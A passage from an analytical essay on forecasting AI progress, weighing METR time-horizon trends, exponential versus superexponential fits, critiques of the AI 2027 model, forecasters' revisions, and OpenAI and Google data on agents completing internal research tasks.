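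Moss considered fitting a line with one break but skipped it because the fits took so long to run. A reader later fitted one to METR's public data and put the break in early 2024, with growth more than seven times as steep afterwards. The reader then mixed the broken line with a straight one, weighting them by how well each predicted left-out data. The broken line got 64 percent of the weight, which the reader described as leaning towards it but not clearly favoring it.

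Nguyen and Fithian found in October that tasks barely get harder for AIs as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. This flat stretch could also produce a temporary steep section, because the horizon of an AI improving at a constant rate would rise quickly through that range and then slow down. The leading models crossed it in 2023 and 2024, close to the supposed break. However, Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI's ability without converting it into minutes, and after rescaling, those scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly. METR's curve seems to have smoothed over the flat stretch, so the stretch probably didn't cause the bend on METR's chart. It would matter more on a chart of the corrected horizons. Nguyen and Fithian don't challenge the exponential trend itself, and their model doesn't use release dates.

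### Could growth be levelling off?

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's 15 leading models up to November 2025. Growth on such a curve is fastest at the inflection point, halfway to the ceiling. They estimated that this point fell on June 6, 2025, already in the past, whereas METR had placed it far in the future. The S-curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

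Those errors are measured in minutes, which largely explains the result. METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for a two-second horizon and a two-hour one. In minutes, the same factor-of-two error is far larger for GPT-5 than for GPT-2, so the S-curve is mostly a fit to the last few models. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison wasn't fair and that they had tested the curves only on the data used to fit them.

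They also offered a reason to expect a plateau. Their second model multiplies a language model's basic ability by its reasoning ability, each of which follows its own S-curve. Growth in basic ability slows around November 2024, just as reasoning takes off, so the product keeps rising quickly for a while. Reasoning then passes its inflection point in June 2026, and without another breakthrough of similar size, the horizon levels off. This is close to the reinforcement-learning story, except that METR's earlier trend may already include the effects of several such breakthroughs, and there is no obvious reason for breakthroughs to stop now.

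Later measurements count against the simple S-curve. The best models around June 2025 had horizons of a little under two hours on the original tasks, which implies a ceiling of about four hours. The lower end of METR's interval for Mythos Preview is 8.5 hours. That estimate comes from a newer suite, which gave most recent models somewhat higher scores, but less than double. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* put the forecast first in a "hall of fame" of premature plateaus because the next model released was far off the curve. The two-part model couldn't be tested as quickly because its forecast matches METR's trend until July 2026. By then the original tasks couldn't measure the best models well enough to test it.

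### Hilton's 5 percent

Hilton used METR's original data in 2025 to set his limit of about 5 percent on a superexponential fit (*Jacob Hilton's Shortform*). He thought superexponential growth was fairly likely once AI sped up AI research, but argued that the existing measurements gave almost no information about when that would happen.

Hilton's main argument was that reinforcement learning accounted for the recent speed-up and that its effect would be temporary. Another new technique could produce a second burst, but the shape of the first doesn't show how often new techniques arrive. The five-year trend is a better guide because it probably includes several such techniques. He added that complicated measures often speed up or slow down for reasons nobody identifies, so a temporary cause would have been the best guess even if no specific cause were known.

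He also had a theoretical reason to expect exponential growth. An AI practising on tasks twice as long gets feedback half as often, so it should need roughly twice the computing power to learn them. If computing power and algorithms improve exponentially, horizons should too. He didn't think AI was yet doing enough AI research to make growth faster than exponential. That last premise now looks wrong if METR is right that most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic comes from AI's help.

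Hilton proposed extending an exponential trend measured over a period as long as the forecast, instead of fitting a superexponential curve. For example, a one-year forecast would extend the trend of the last year, and a five-year forecast would extend the trend of the last five. This allows for a recent change of slope without assuming that the slope will keep changing.

The AI Futures Project agreed that the data were little help in telling exponential from superexponential growth, so the two sides' probabilities conflict less than they seem. Hilton's 5 percent concerns a fit to the horizons METR had measured by 2025, while Lifland's 90 percent concerns how the horizon responds to effective compute, which METR's chart doesn't show.

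In 2026 Hilton questioned his own argument because AI seemed to have moved through mathematics, from school problems to Millennium Prize problems, faster than exponential growth would allow. If a careful study confirmed this, he wrote, it would be substantial evidence against his assumption that how long a task takes people tracks the amount of work an AI does per piece of feedback. Such a study would have to count failed attempts at similar problems, account for the computing power used on each, and decide which mathematicians to time. A commenter saw no obvious upward bend in Epoch's index for mathematics, apart from a possible jump with GPT-6 Astra. Hilton replied that the index could rise linearly while the human time horizon accelerated.

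### How long a test would take

Suppose a forecaster wants to test an exponential that doubles every four months against a curve whose first doubling takes four months and whose *d* is 0.9. METR's estimates are often uncertain by a factor of two either way, a standard error of about half a doubling. Growth is the difference between two estimates, so if their errors are independent, its standard error is about 0.5 × √2, or 0.7 doublings.

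For a result exactly on the faster curve, with errors that follow a bell curve:

likelihood ratio = exp(gap² ÷ (2 × error²))

The gap here is the difference between the two predictions, in doublings.

| Months | Doublings, exponential | Doublings, d = 0.9 | Ratio of horizons | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 1.16 |
| 18 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 2.3 | 4 |
| 24 | 6.0 | 8.7 | 6.5 | over 1,000 |

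After one year, data that exactly matched the superexponential curve would raise a forecaster's probability of superexponential growth from 50 percent to only 54 percent. After two years, the same match would appear to favor superexponential growth overwhelmingly, because the gap between that curve and the exponential one compounds and the formula squares it.

But the test assumes that the exponential's doubling time is known to be exactly four months, whereas forecasters estimate it from the same data. An exponential that doubles every 3.5 months would also produce 3.4 doublings in the first year, so the one-year result would be no evidence for the curve. An exponential that doubles every 2.8 months would produce 8.7 doublings in two years. That rate is plausible, since METR estimates a doubling time of 89 days, or 2.9 months, for models since 2024.

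A forecaster who doesn't know the slope needs at least three measurements to detect a bend. Any straight line predicts the same number of doublings in both years, while the curve predicts 3.4 in the first year and 5.3 in the second, a difference of 1.9. The error in that difference is about 1.2 doublings, because an error in the middle measurement affects both years. Two years of data exactly on the curve would give a likelihood ratio of about 3.5 against the best-fitting line. That would raise someone who gave the curve a 5 percent probability to 16 percent, and someone who gave it 90 percent to 97, so the two would still disagree about as much as before.

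Testing more models helps less than it seems to because they all take the same tasks. If their errors were independent, ten models lying exactly on the faster curve after one year would raise the ratio from 1.16 to about 4.5. But *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that the original suite had only 14 tasks of between one and four hours, the range that the leading models crossed in 2025. Errors in the measured lengths of one or two of those tasks could shift every model's result in the same direction.

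The essay also suggests that METR's logistic curve produces the exponential trend almost automatically. A METR researcher tried a different curve, and the trend was still exponential. The researcher attributed this to task lengths being spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale while models' raw scores rose at a steady rate. If that is right, a gap or cluster among the longer tasks could make the trend depart from an exponential even if scores kept rising steadily.

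An error that multiplied every horizon by the same amount would not affect measured growth, but most of the known errors are larger at the top of the range. If METR has recorded its longest tasks at twice their true length, the last measurement could be a full doubling too high, which is about half of the 1.9 doublings the test is meant to detect. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in METR's curve-fitting that exaggerated growth by lowering the weakest models' horizons and raising the strongest models'. Other reasonable curves cut recent models' horizons by up to 35 percent, or 0.6 doublings, which is more than the gap between the exponential and the faster curve after one year.

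### Getting better evidence

The largest obstacle is the shortage of long tasks. Starting from a one-hour horizon, the faster curve passes 16 hours after about 14 months, when the exponential would have reached 11 hours. METR's original suite can't measure horizons beyond 16 hours, which is too short for the curves to separate clearly. Starting from 16 hours, a two-year test would need tasks long enough to tell whether the horizon had reached about six months of full-time work, as on the exponential, or more than three years, as on the faster curve.

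Tasks of one to four weeks would be a more realistic start than tasks of several years, since nobody is likely to pay several engineers to spend three years each on a test question. People would need to complete these tasks, because adding more long tasks with guessed lengths would increase the errors most likely to look like a bend in the trend. Another option is to track horizons at a stricter success rate, such as 80 percent. These horizons are several times shorter, so they stay within the range of the tasks for longer, although METR would need a curve that is less sensitive to careless mistakes on easy tasks.

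Testers also need to run old and new models on the same tasks with the same software. That gets harder every year because companies withdraw old models, which is partly why METR re-ran so few. Keeping a fixed set of tasks alongside the new ones would at least show how much of a change in slope came from changing the tasks.

Results for unreleased models would help because METR plots models by release date. If a company starts releasing models sooner after training them, the line becomes steeper for a while even though research hasn't sped up. Holding models back has the opposite effect. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz argued in November 2026 that one sudden step at Mythos could explain the public models alone, but not Anthropic's capability scores for its internal models. Those scores support acceleration, but they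 don't give a value for *d* because they aren't time horizons.

Predictions made before the results are known would be a fairer test than more fits to old data, as long as the rival growth curves predict different results. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project argued for faster growth a few days before OpenAI released new models, and *AI Futures* reported that the models had landed on the group's faster curve instead of METR's seven-month trend. That success counts against the old trend, but an exponential trend that had become steeper in 2024 would have passed the same test.

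Opus 4.6 is a similar case. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR employee, noted that the old trend implied a best horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. The author's forecasts from a month earlier already looked much too conservative. But Opus 4.6 came out about two and a half months after Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. From that starting point, a doubling time of 196 days predicts a horizon of about 7 hours for Opus 4.6, 131 days predicts about 8, and 89 days predicts about 9. METR's interval for Opus 4.6, 5 to 66 hours, includes all three predictions.

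In a better contest, each side would publish how many doublings it expects in each of the next four half-years, with the tasks and the treatment of cheating fixed beforehand. In the worked example, the exponential gives 1.5 doublings in every half-year, while the curve with a *d* of 0.9 gives 1.5, 1.8, 2.3 and 3.0.

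## How far a changed measurement should move a date

Even a forecaster who knew which growth curve was right would still have to turn doublings into months. Suppose the best AI now has a 50 percent time horizon of 16 hours, and the forecaster thinks an Automated Coder will need 2,000 hours, about a working year. The target is 125 times the present horizon, which is just under seven doublings. If growth is exponential:

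months to target = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ present horizon)

The wait is 28 months if each doubling takes four months, 35 months if each takes five, and 49 months if each takes seven. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 90 percent as long as the one before (*d* = 0.9), the wait is 21 months.

### What moves the date most

A new measurement should change the forecast date only if it differs from what the forecaster expected. If the forecaster expected the horizon to double in four months and it does, the target is one doubling closer, but four months have passed, so the date stays the same.

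A horizon 10 percent longer than expected is about 0.14 doublings ahead of the forecast, which brings the date forward by 17 days if the doubling time is four months. A horizon twice as long as expected brings it forward by four months. Cutting the doubling time from five months to four brings it forward by seven months, because each of the seven remaining doublings takes a month less. Thomas Kwa made a similar point about the original time-horizon paper in a METR note. He wrote that the slope of the long-run trend and the date when it would reach one month of work, which was 2030, mattered much more than the exact horizon of any one model.

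The target can matter more than either the horizon or the doubling time. The table starts from 16 hours each time.

| Target horizon | Doublings | Months, doubling every 4 | Months, doubling every 5 | Months, doubling every 7 | Months, first doubling 4, d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 14 | 17 | 24 | 12 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 28 | 35 | 49 | 21 |
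| Three working years | 8.6 | 34 | 43 | 60 | 24 |
| 125 working years | 13.9 | 56 | 70 | 98 | 31 |

Forecasters choose the target mostly by judgement, and they disagree widely. In the discussion of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Kwa called targets of three years and 125 years "complete overkill" for the point where experiments and research taste, rather than coding, limit progress. One of the model's developers replied that about 130 years might be reasonable. Raising the target from one year to 125 years adds 28 months to a forecast at a steady four-month doubling time, but only 10 months if *d* is 0.9.

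The starting point also depends on the required reliability. If the forecaster wants 80 percent reliability and the AI's 80 percent horizon is two hours, the target is three more doublings away, which takes another year at four months per doubling.

### Correcting for noise

A horizon that comes in at twice the expected length shouldn't move the date by the full four months, because some of the surprise is probably measurement error. How much to believe depends on how uncertain the forecaster was beforehand and how uncertain the measurement is:

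share to believe = (trend error)² ÷ ((trend error)² + (measurement error)²)

Suppose the trend's prediction has a standard error of 0.5 doublings and the measurement has a standard error of 1.0. The share is 0.25 ÷ 1.25, or 0.2. A result one doubling above the prediction should raise the estimate by 0.2 doublings and move the date by 0.8 months.

A standard error of one doubling is about what METR's own interval implies for Claude Opus 4.6. That interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, or 3.7 doublings, and a 95 percent interval is about four standard errors wide. For a model in the middle of the task range, the error is closer to half a doubling. With that smaller error, the share rises to 0.5 and the same surprise moves the date by two months.

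We can also convert analysis choices into months of progress. At a four-month doubling time, leaving out the public tasks lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by almost three months of progress, and using a different curve lowers it by up to two and a half. When METR treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, recent models' horizons fell by 10 to 15 percent, or less than a month. All of these effects are bigger than a 10 percent lead over a rival model, which equals 17 days of progress.

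The formula assumes that both errors follow bell curves, so it shouldn't be trusted with an extreme result. With the errors above, a horizon three doublings above the prediction would happen less than once in 200 measurements. The formula would move the estimate by 0.6 doublings, but a sensible forecaster would first check for cheating or a broken test. If the result held up, it would be a reason to doubt the trend.

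### When to change the slope

Suppose five new models all score one doubling above the trend. If their errors were independent, the average would be much more reliable than a single result, and the estimate should rise by 0.56 doublings, or a little over two months. But the models are all tested on the same tasks, which can make their errors correlated. If the correlation is 0.5, the estimate should rise by only 0.29 doublings, or about five weeks.

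Several high results in a row may reflect a one-time jump rather than a faster slope. After a jump, later models stay the same distance above the old trend line, but with a faster slope the gap keeps growing. If the forecaster expected a doubling every five months and the true figure is four, the gap is 0.3 doublings after six months, 0.6 after a year and 1.2 after two years. The forecaster therefore can't tell a jump from a faster slope using five models released in the same spring, however impressive they are.

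The forecaster can correct an observed slope for noise in the same way as a single result. Say the expected rate is 2.4 doublings a year (one every five months), with a standard error of 0.4. The measured rate is 3 doublings a year, and the start and end measurements each have an error of half a doubling.

| Length of record | Share to believe | Revised doubling time | Months for seven doublings |
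|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.0 months | 35 |
| One year | 24% | 4.7 months | 33 |
| Two years | 56% | 4.4 months | 31 |
| Three years | 74% | 4.2 months | 29 |

After one year of growth at the faster rate, the date should move by only two months, although accepting the new rate outright would move it by seven. A longer record makes the estimated slope much more reliable, because the same error at each end changes the slope less when the ends are further apart. Several results therefore justify a new slope when they cover at least a year or two, the gap from the old trend keeps widening, and METR ran old and new models on the same tasks. Support from a different kind of test would also help, since it wouldn't share the same mislabelled tasks.

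Forecasters can go badly wrong when they extrapolate from short records. The jump from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 implies a doubling time of slightly over two months. A forecaster who extended that pace would have put the 2,000-hour target 15 months away.

### How sensitive published models are to *d*

In the simple example, changing *d* from 1 to 0.9 brought the target seven months closer. In the AI Futures Model, changing *d* can move dates by years. With the model's default settings from December 2025, changing *d* from 0.92 to 1 moved the arrival of superintelligence from July 2034 to some time after 2045. With settings designed to produce a 2027 scenario, changing *d* from 0.85 to 1 moved it from December 2027 to November 2034. Kwa gives a range of 2028 to 2050 for the arrival of an Automated Coder.

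More doublings remain in these models than in the simple example, and with a later date, more of them fall in years when growth in computing power has slowed. A longer present doubling time can delay the date about as much as a higher *d*. When one of the developers raised *d* to 0.99, the projected date for the Automated Coder was January 2040. Restoring *d* and raising the present doubling time to nine and a half months gave December 2039.

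A forecaster's other settings can also offset *d*. In December 2025 Kokotajlo's model put the Automated Coder in 2029. Switching to pure exponential growth moved it to 2034, and also using the doubling time of about four months seen in recent models brought it back to 2030. So someone who rejects Kokotajlo's argument for superexponential growth but accepts the recent doubling time would differ from him by only about a year. However, Kokotajlo wasn't sure he should hold the target fixed, because rejecting superexponential growth changes what a long horizon means.

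Lifland had little evidence on which to base his estimate of *d*. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* gives the values implied by his guesses about how hard different jumps are. Comparing the jump from one to four hours with the jump from one to four weeks implied a *d* of 0.93, and comparing one to four weeks with one to four years implied 0.7. He settled on 0.92, partly because 0.7 fitted past data badly. If the first doubling takes four months, the seven doublings take 23 months at 0.93 and 12 months at 0.7.

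Kwa responded by building a model that doesn't use the time horizon. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has 8 adjustable parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. In the model, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do rises along an S-curve as effective compute grows, and people do the rest. The same researchers get through the work twice as fast when AI can do half the tasks and a hundred times as fast when it can do 99 percent, although computing power still limits how much that helps. Kwa made the forecast more conservative by ruling out superexponential growth in ability and keeping the share below 100 percent, but the median date for 99 percent automation was still 2032.

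The two inputs that mattered most were how quickly software improvements get harder to find and how much extra capability it takes to automate more tasks. Setting the first near the pessimistic end of its range moved the median only to 2034. The median passed 2036 only when both inputs had pessimistic values. That spread is much narrower than 2028 to 2050, partly because of the ranges Kwa chose, which he described as educated guesses. He also doubted that anyone could test the model on earlier years, because AI did so little of the research before 2025. The model is useful mainly as evidence that a date in the early 2030s doesn't depend on *d* being below 1.

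### titotal's critique of the *AI 2027* model

Mistakes in a model can move a date further than any measurement. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a critique of the forecasting model behind *AI 2027*. The model predicted when a company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task that the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. In the model's superexponential version, the 80 percent horizon started at 15 minutes, the first doubling took four and a half months, and *d* was 0.9.

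titotal noticed that the date at which the horizon becomes infinite hardly depends on the AI's present ability. The formula for that date, T ÷ (1 − d), gives 45 months with these settings and doesn't include the present horizon. An AI with a 15-minute horizon would reach a ten-year horizon in 37 months. One with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds, 60 billion times shorter, would get there in 45.

The AI Futures Project replied that anyone who lowers the present horizon should also lengthen the present doubling time. It argued that each doubling gets easier as the AI becomes more capable, so the doubling time depends on the horizon, and a lower present horizon should shift the whole curve to a later date. With that correction, the 15-nanosecond AI would need about 160 extra years instead of eight months.

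The reply answers the objection and also affects how a forecaster should read an ordinary surprise. Suppose *d* is 0.9 and the horizon turns out to be 32 hours when the forecaster expected 16. If the forecaster keeps the present doubling time at four months, the surprise removes the last and shortest doubling, which brings the date forward by about two months. If the forecaster shifts the curve, the surprise removes the first doubling and brings the date forward by four months. Shifting the curve makes more sense if the forecaster believes the skills argument for a low *d*, but it requires knowing the doubling time at each horizon, and METR's data are too noisy to estimate those times precisely.

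titotal also ran the model backwards and found that its superexponential curve fitted past horizons poorly. The AI Futures Project traced this largely to a bug and said that the fit looked much better once it had fixed the code. It admitted that this was luck, since nobody had checked the fit before publication. It also agreed with titotal that many different curves fit the data, but it stood by its theoretical arguments for superexponential growth.

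The group fixed the problems found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and made a few smaller improvements of its own. With Lifland's settings, these changes moved the median for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55 percent to about 30 percent. Nine months of the shift in the median came from a single bug in the code that estimated how much AI would speed up research on the way to a superhuman coder.

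No new measurement caused that 27-month delay. At a four-month doubling time, a measured horizon would have to be more than 100 times shorter than expected to delay the 2,000-hour target by as much. Other forecasts besides *AI 2027* have had errors this large, which can make a forecast too late as well as too early. Kokotajlo pointed out that Tom Davidson's earlier Full Takeoff Model had some key inputs badly wrong, and that correcting them would move its median for transformative AI from about 2040 to about 2030.

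titotal concluded that people shouldn't base life decisions on models like this one, and recommended plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty. Lifland answered that people can't avoid forecasting. Someone who ignores AI when deciding whether to go to law school is implicitly assuming that AGI is far away. He is right about that, but it only shows that people need some forecast. A model whose median can move by 27 months after an outside review deserves a wide range of dates around it, and 30 percent by the end of 2027 was still far too high to ignore.

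### Greenblatt's revision after GPT-5

In August 2025, Greenblatt lowered his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the start of 2029 from about 25 percent to 15 percent, and his probability for the start of 2033 from 50 percent to 45 percent. If his revised probability keeps rising after the start of 2033 at its average rate between those two dates, the revision moved his median date about eight months later.

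The measurement of GPT-5 can explain only a little of this. GPT-5's horizon was about 0.27 doublings shorter than he had predicted. At the 170-day doubling time he expected, that puts it about six weeks behind his prediction, or one to three weeks once the gap is corrected for noise.

Most of the evidence came from the absence of a leap in AI progress in 2025. Early that year, Greenblatt had thought there were reasonably good arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. Companies had greatly scaled up reinforcement learning and trained several models much larger than GPT-4, but no jump followed. GPT-5 fell 1.8 doublings short of eight hours. Given the standard errors used earlier, a result that low is three to four times as likely if horizons were heading for the 2.75 hours he had predicted than if they were heading for eight. Greenblatt's cut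 implies a likelihood ratio of a little under two, which is reasonable because automation by 2029 didn't require a leap in 2025.

The rest was judgement about what has to happen after the horizon gets long. Redwood Research published his reasoning in steps:

- At a 170-day doubling time, AI would complete month-long tasks with 80 percent reliability in about four years. Doing so by the start of 2028 would take a doubling every 96 days, and Greenblatt gave that a 25 percent chance.
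- Going from there to full automation of research engineering would probably take more than a year, and his median was about two years.
- Going from automated engineering to full automation of AI research would take roughly another three months to a year and a half.

Adding the middle guesses together gives a date between late 2031 and early 2033. The first four years come from METR's trend, but no measurement supports the other two or three. Greenblatt's main disagreements with Kokotajlo were about how long the second step would take and how fast horizons would double, not about GPT-5's score. Greenblatt gave a 10 or 15 percent chance that horizons would double twice as fast as he expected before AI could handle month-long tasks, and Kokotajlo gave around 35 percent.

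A reader asked whether Greenblatt was reading too much into one release. OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run, which would make it weak evidence of how far the technology had come. The worry is fair, and Greenblatt himself suspected that GPT-5 didn't use a substantially better base model. But he was also relying on the fact that no other company had made a leap in the first seven months of the year.

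By March 2026 he had reversed the change. His probability of full automation by the same deadline, the end of 2028, had risen from around 15 percent to a bit below 30. Redwood Research listed several reasons, including demonstrations of AI completing huge software projects and an expected increase in training compute. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had also beaten his expectations. He didn't consider that much of an update by itself, because some models are bound to be large jumps, but then Opus 4.6 beat his expectations again. The noise correction works in roughly the same way, giving little weight to a first surprise and more to a second.

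The reversal implies a likelihood ratio of about two, which cancelled the earlier cut and left his forecast slightly above where it started. It is reasonable for a forecast to fall and then recover as the evidence changes. But the 2025 shortfall was a weak basis for any revision, because METR's later switch of task suites raised its estimate of GPT-5's horizon by more than twice the shortfall, measured in doublings.

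### The AI Futures Project's revision of April 2026

The April 2026 revision that moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 also moved Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for Top-Expert-Dominating AI came forward by about a year and a half. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave these main reasons:

| Reason | Mostly data or judgement? |
|---|---|
| METR's new task suite showed a faster trend | Data, from a changed test |
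| Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed on the fast trend | Data |
| Further analysis of the doubling time in existing results | Judgement about old data |
| Kokotajlo cut the required 80 percent horizon from three years to one | Judgement |

The first three led Kokotajlo to cut his estimate of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. The group didn't publish how much of the move came from each reason, but a rough calculation is possible. Suppose the 80 percent horizon was one hour and *d* was 0.9. Reaching three years of work takes 40 months with a first doubling of 5.5 months and 29 months with a first doubling of 4. Lowering the target to one year then reduces the wait to 27 months. The shorter doubling time therefore saves about 11 months and the lower target about 2. If growth is exponential, they save 19 months and 6 months respectively.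 The full model has many more parts, but Kokotajlo's lower target, which looks like the most subjective step, probably moved his date less than the new doubling time did.

The new doubling time was a less direct observation than it seems. Changing the tasks had shortened METR's estimated doubling time by about a fifth, both for models since 2023 and for models since 2024. Applying the same cut to 5.5 months gives 4.4, which would account for Lifland's whole revision and for about eight of the 11 months in the calculation for Kokotajlo. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reported that the new estimates generally fell within the old confidence intervals. Better tasks are a good reason to correct a slope, so the group was right to use them. But a large part of the move may have come from re-measuring existing models, and a reader who took it as a sign that AI had sped up since December would have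 been partly mistaken.

There is also some risk of double counting. Opus 4.6's horizon helped support the faster doubling time, and Kokotajlo lowered the target because the model impressed him. The two steps can be separate evidence, since the first concerns how long the horizon is and the second concerns how useful an AI with that horizon is, but only if Kokotajlo was impressed by something beyond the long tasks that METR had already scored.

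In December, Kokotajlo thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not, and he wrote that continued growth at the current pace would shorten his timeline. Growth continued, and he shortened it by 18 months. He hadn't said in advance how much he would shorten it, so nobody can check whether 18 months was the right amount.

The group also cited three pieces of supporting evidence. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion by early February, nine months after its release. Some researchers at AI companies still predicted automated AI research even sooner than the group did, though the group gave this little weight. Events were also moving at about 65 percent of the speed in *AI 2027*, which would put an Automated Coder in 2028.

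That last figure comes from Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), which compared the scenario's numbers with what had happened. The 65 percent depends on how they combined the numbers. The mean was 75 percent and the median 84 percent when they used individual predictions instead of categories, although they considered that method a worse guide. They also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly later on, so assuming a constant percentage could give too early a date. The comparison is a useful check because it doesn't require choosing a *d* or a target horizon, but it is too imprecise to distinguish 2028 from 2029.

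By August, Lifland and colleagues had stopped relying on the time horizon alone, partly because disagreements about superexponential growth led to such different dates. They added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers, and gave the most weight to the forecast based on programmer speedup.

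## Checking task-length trends against real work

Even if the time horizon keeps doubling on schedule, a forecast based on it could be wrong about when an Automated Coder will arrive. METR measures the horizon on self-contained, automatically marked tasks, but an Automated Coder has to do the engineering of an AI company, which is messier.

Witkin quotes five differences between the tasks and real work that Kwa and colleagues listed in METR's original paper. Besides being marked automatically, the tasks involve no other agents, few of them limit resources, a single mistake rarely ruins them, and little changes in the environment unless the AI changes it. An engineer working on training code shares it with colleagues who are changing it too, uses scarce computing power for each test, and can ruin a long run with one error. Kwa and colleagues also scored the tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness",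 and no model passed more than 30 percent of the messier half. Witkin thinks that should have been the headline result. It was probably a better guide to what AI could do for an employer in early 2025. For a forecast, though, the rate of improvement matters more than the success rate at one time, and Kwa and colleagues found that success rose at a similar rate on both halves.

Code can also pass its tests and still be unusable. METR had open-source maintainers review AI-written changes that had passed the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half. This rejection rate can't be converted directly into a shorter time horizon, because if maintainers rejected half of the passing solutions at every task length, an AI could never succeed more than half the time, and its 50 percent horizon would be zero.

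Witkin's two other complaints seem less serious. About a third of the tasks in HCAST, the collection that supplied most of METR's original suite, have public solutions that an AI might have memorised. But most models' horizons barely moved when METR left the public tasks out of the newer suite. He also objects that METR paid its human participants by the hour, which rewards slowness, but METR also paid bonuses for speed. On a task that took people four hours on average, someone earning $75 an hour would make an extra $75 by taking an hour longer than necessary and an extra $300 by being the fastest to finish.

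### A constant gap or a widening one

Suppose an AI's horizon on METR's tasks is 32 times its horizon on real work, and the ratio never changes. Since 32 is 2 multiplied by itself five times, real work is five doublings behind:

delay = doubling time × log₂(gap)

At four months per doubling, the delay is 20 months, whether the forecaster is waiting for week-long tasks or year-long ones.

If horizons double more slowly on real work than on METR's tasks, the gap widens and the delay grows with the distance to the target. The table starts with a horizon of 16 hours on METR's tasks and 30 minutes on real work. The horizon on METR's tasks doubles every four months throughout.

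| Target | Months, no gap | Months, constant 32-fold gap | Months, real-work horizon doubling every 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working week (40 hours) | 5 | 25 | 38 |
| One working month (167 hours) | 14 | 34 | 50 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 28 | 48 | 72 |

If the gap doubles every year, reaching 512-fold after four years, it delays the week-long target by 33 months and the year-long target by 44. A constant gap causes a much shorter delay when growth is superexponential. If the first doubling takes four months and *d* is 0.9, the same 32-fold gap delays the year-long target by only eight months.

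### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

Until September 2026, nobody outside the AI companies had good data on which gap was real. That month, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported how often coding agents completed the tasks that the company's own researchers gave them. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need. Success rates generally rose from January to July in several of these groups, but people still intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months.

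The November update, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), gave figures for tasks that agents completed on their own:

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of assignments to monitor training runs, 35 percent of those to launch them, and 25 percent of those to write code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) also reports success rates of 58 percent for analysis and 43 percent for building research infrastructure. Most of the low figures are for engineering, the work an Automated Coder would have to take over.

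In September OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The announcement can be true despite the 35 percent success rate on tasks of four to eight hours, because the definition covers only well-defined tasks and doesn't set a success rate. A forecaster should give the success rates much more weight than the announcement.

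OpenAI grouped tasks by estimated length to calculate its success rates, and those estimates can be far off. Each group spans only a factor of two, so many tasks are probably in the wrong one. Hard tasks end up among the short ones and easy tasks among the long ones, which makes success seem to depend less on length than it does. OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Those are presumably the hardest to judge, so even this sample of real work leans towards work that someone can check.

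Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon in October, but only for a single period, so it can't show growth. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* puts the 80 percent horizon at Google at about nine minutes. Google's safety report on the model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though some parts were becoming automated with people still involved.

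### Naam's case against the benchmark trend

For OpenAI, Naam estimates an 80 percent horizon of 16 minutes, after raising the reported figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. He then compares both companies with METR's trend. Among the models METR has tested, the 80 percent horizon doubled with each gain of about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Extending that relationship gives OpenAI a horizon of roughly nine hours, 33 times longer than his estimate, and Google one of roughly six hours, 41 times longer. The original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 100 times too high. Naam adds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80 percent horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than either the scenario or METR's trend predicts.

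If the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps stay constant, they amount to a delay of 20 to 21 months, at four months per doubling. But Naam is comparing real work with an extrapolation. The longest 80 percent horizon on METR's chart, for Claude Mythos Preview, is about four hours, only 15 times OpenAI's figure.

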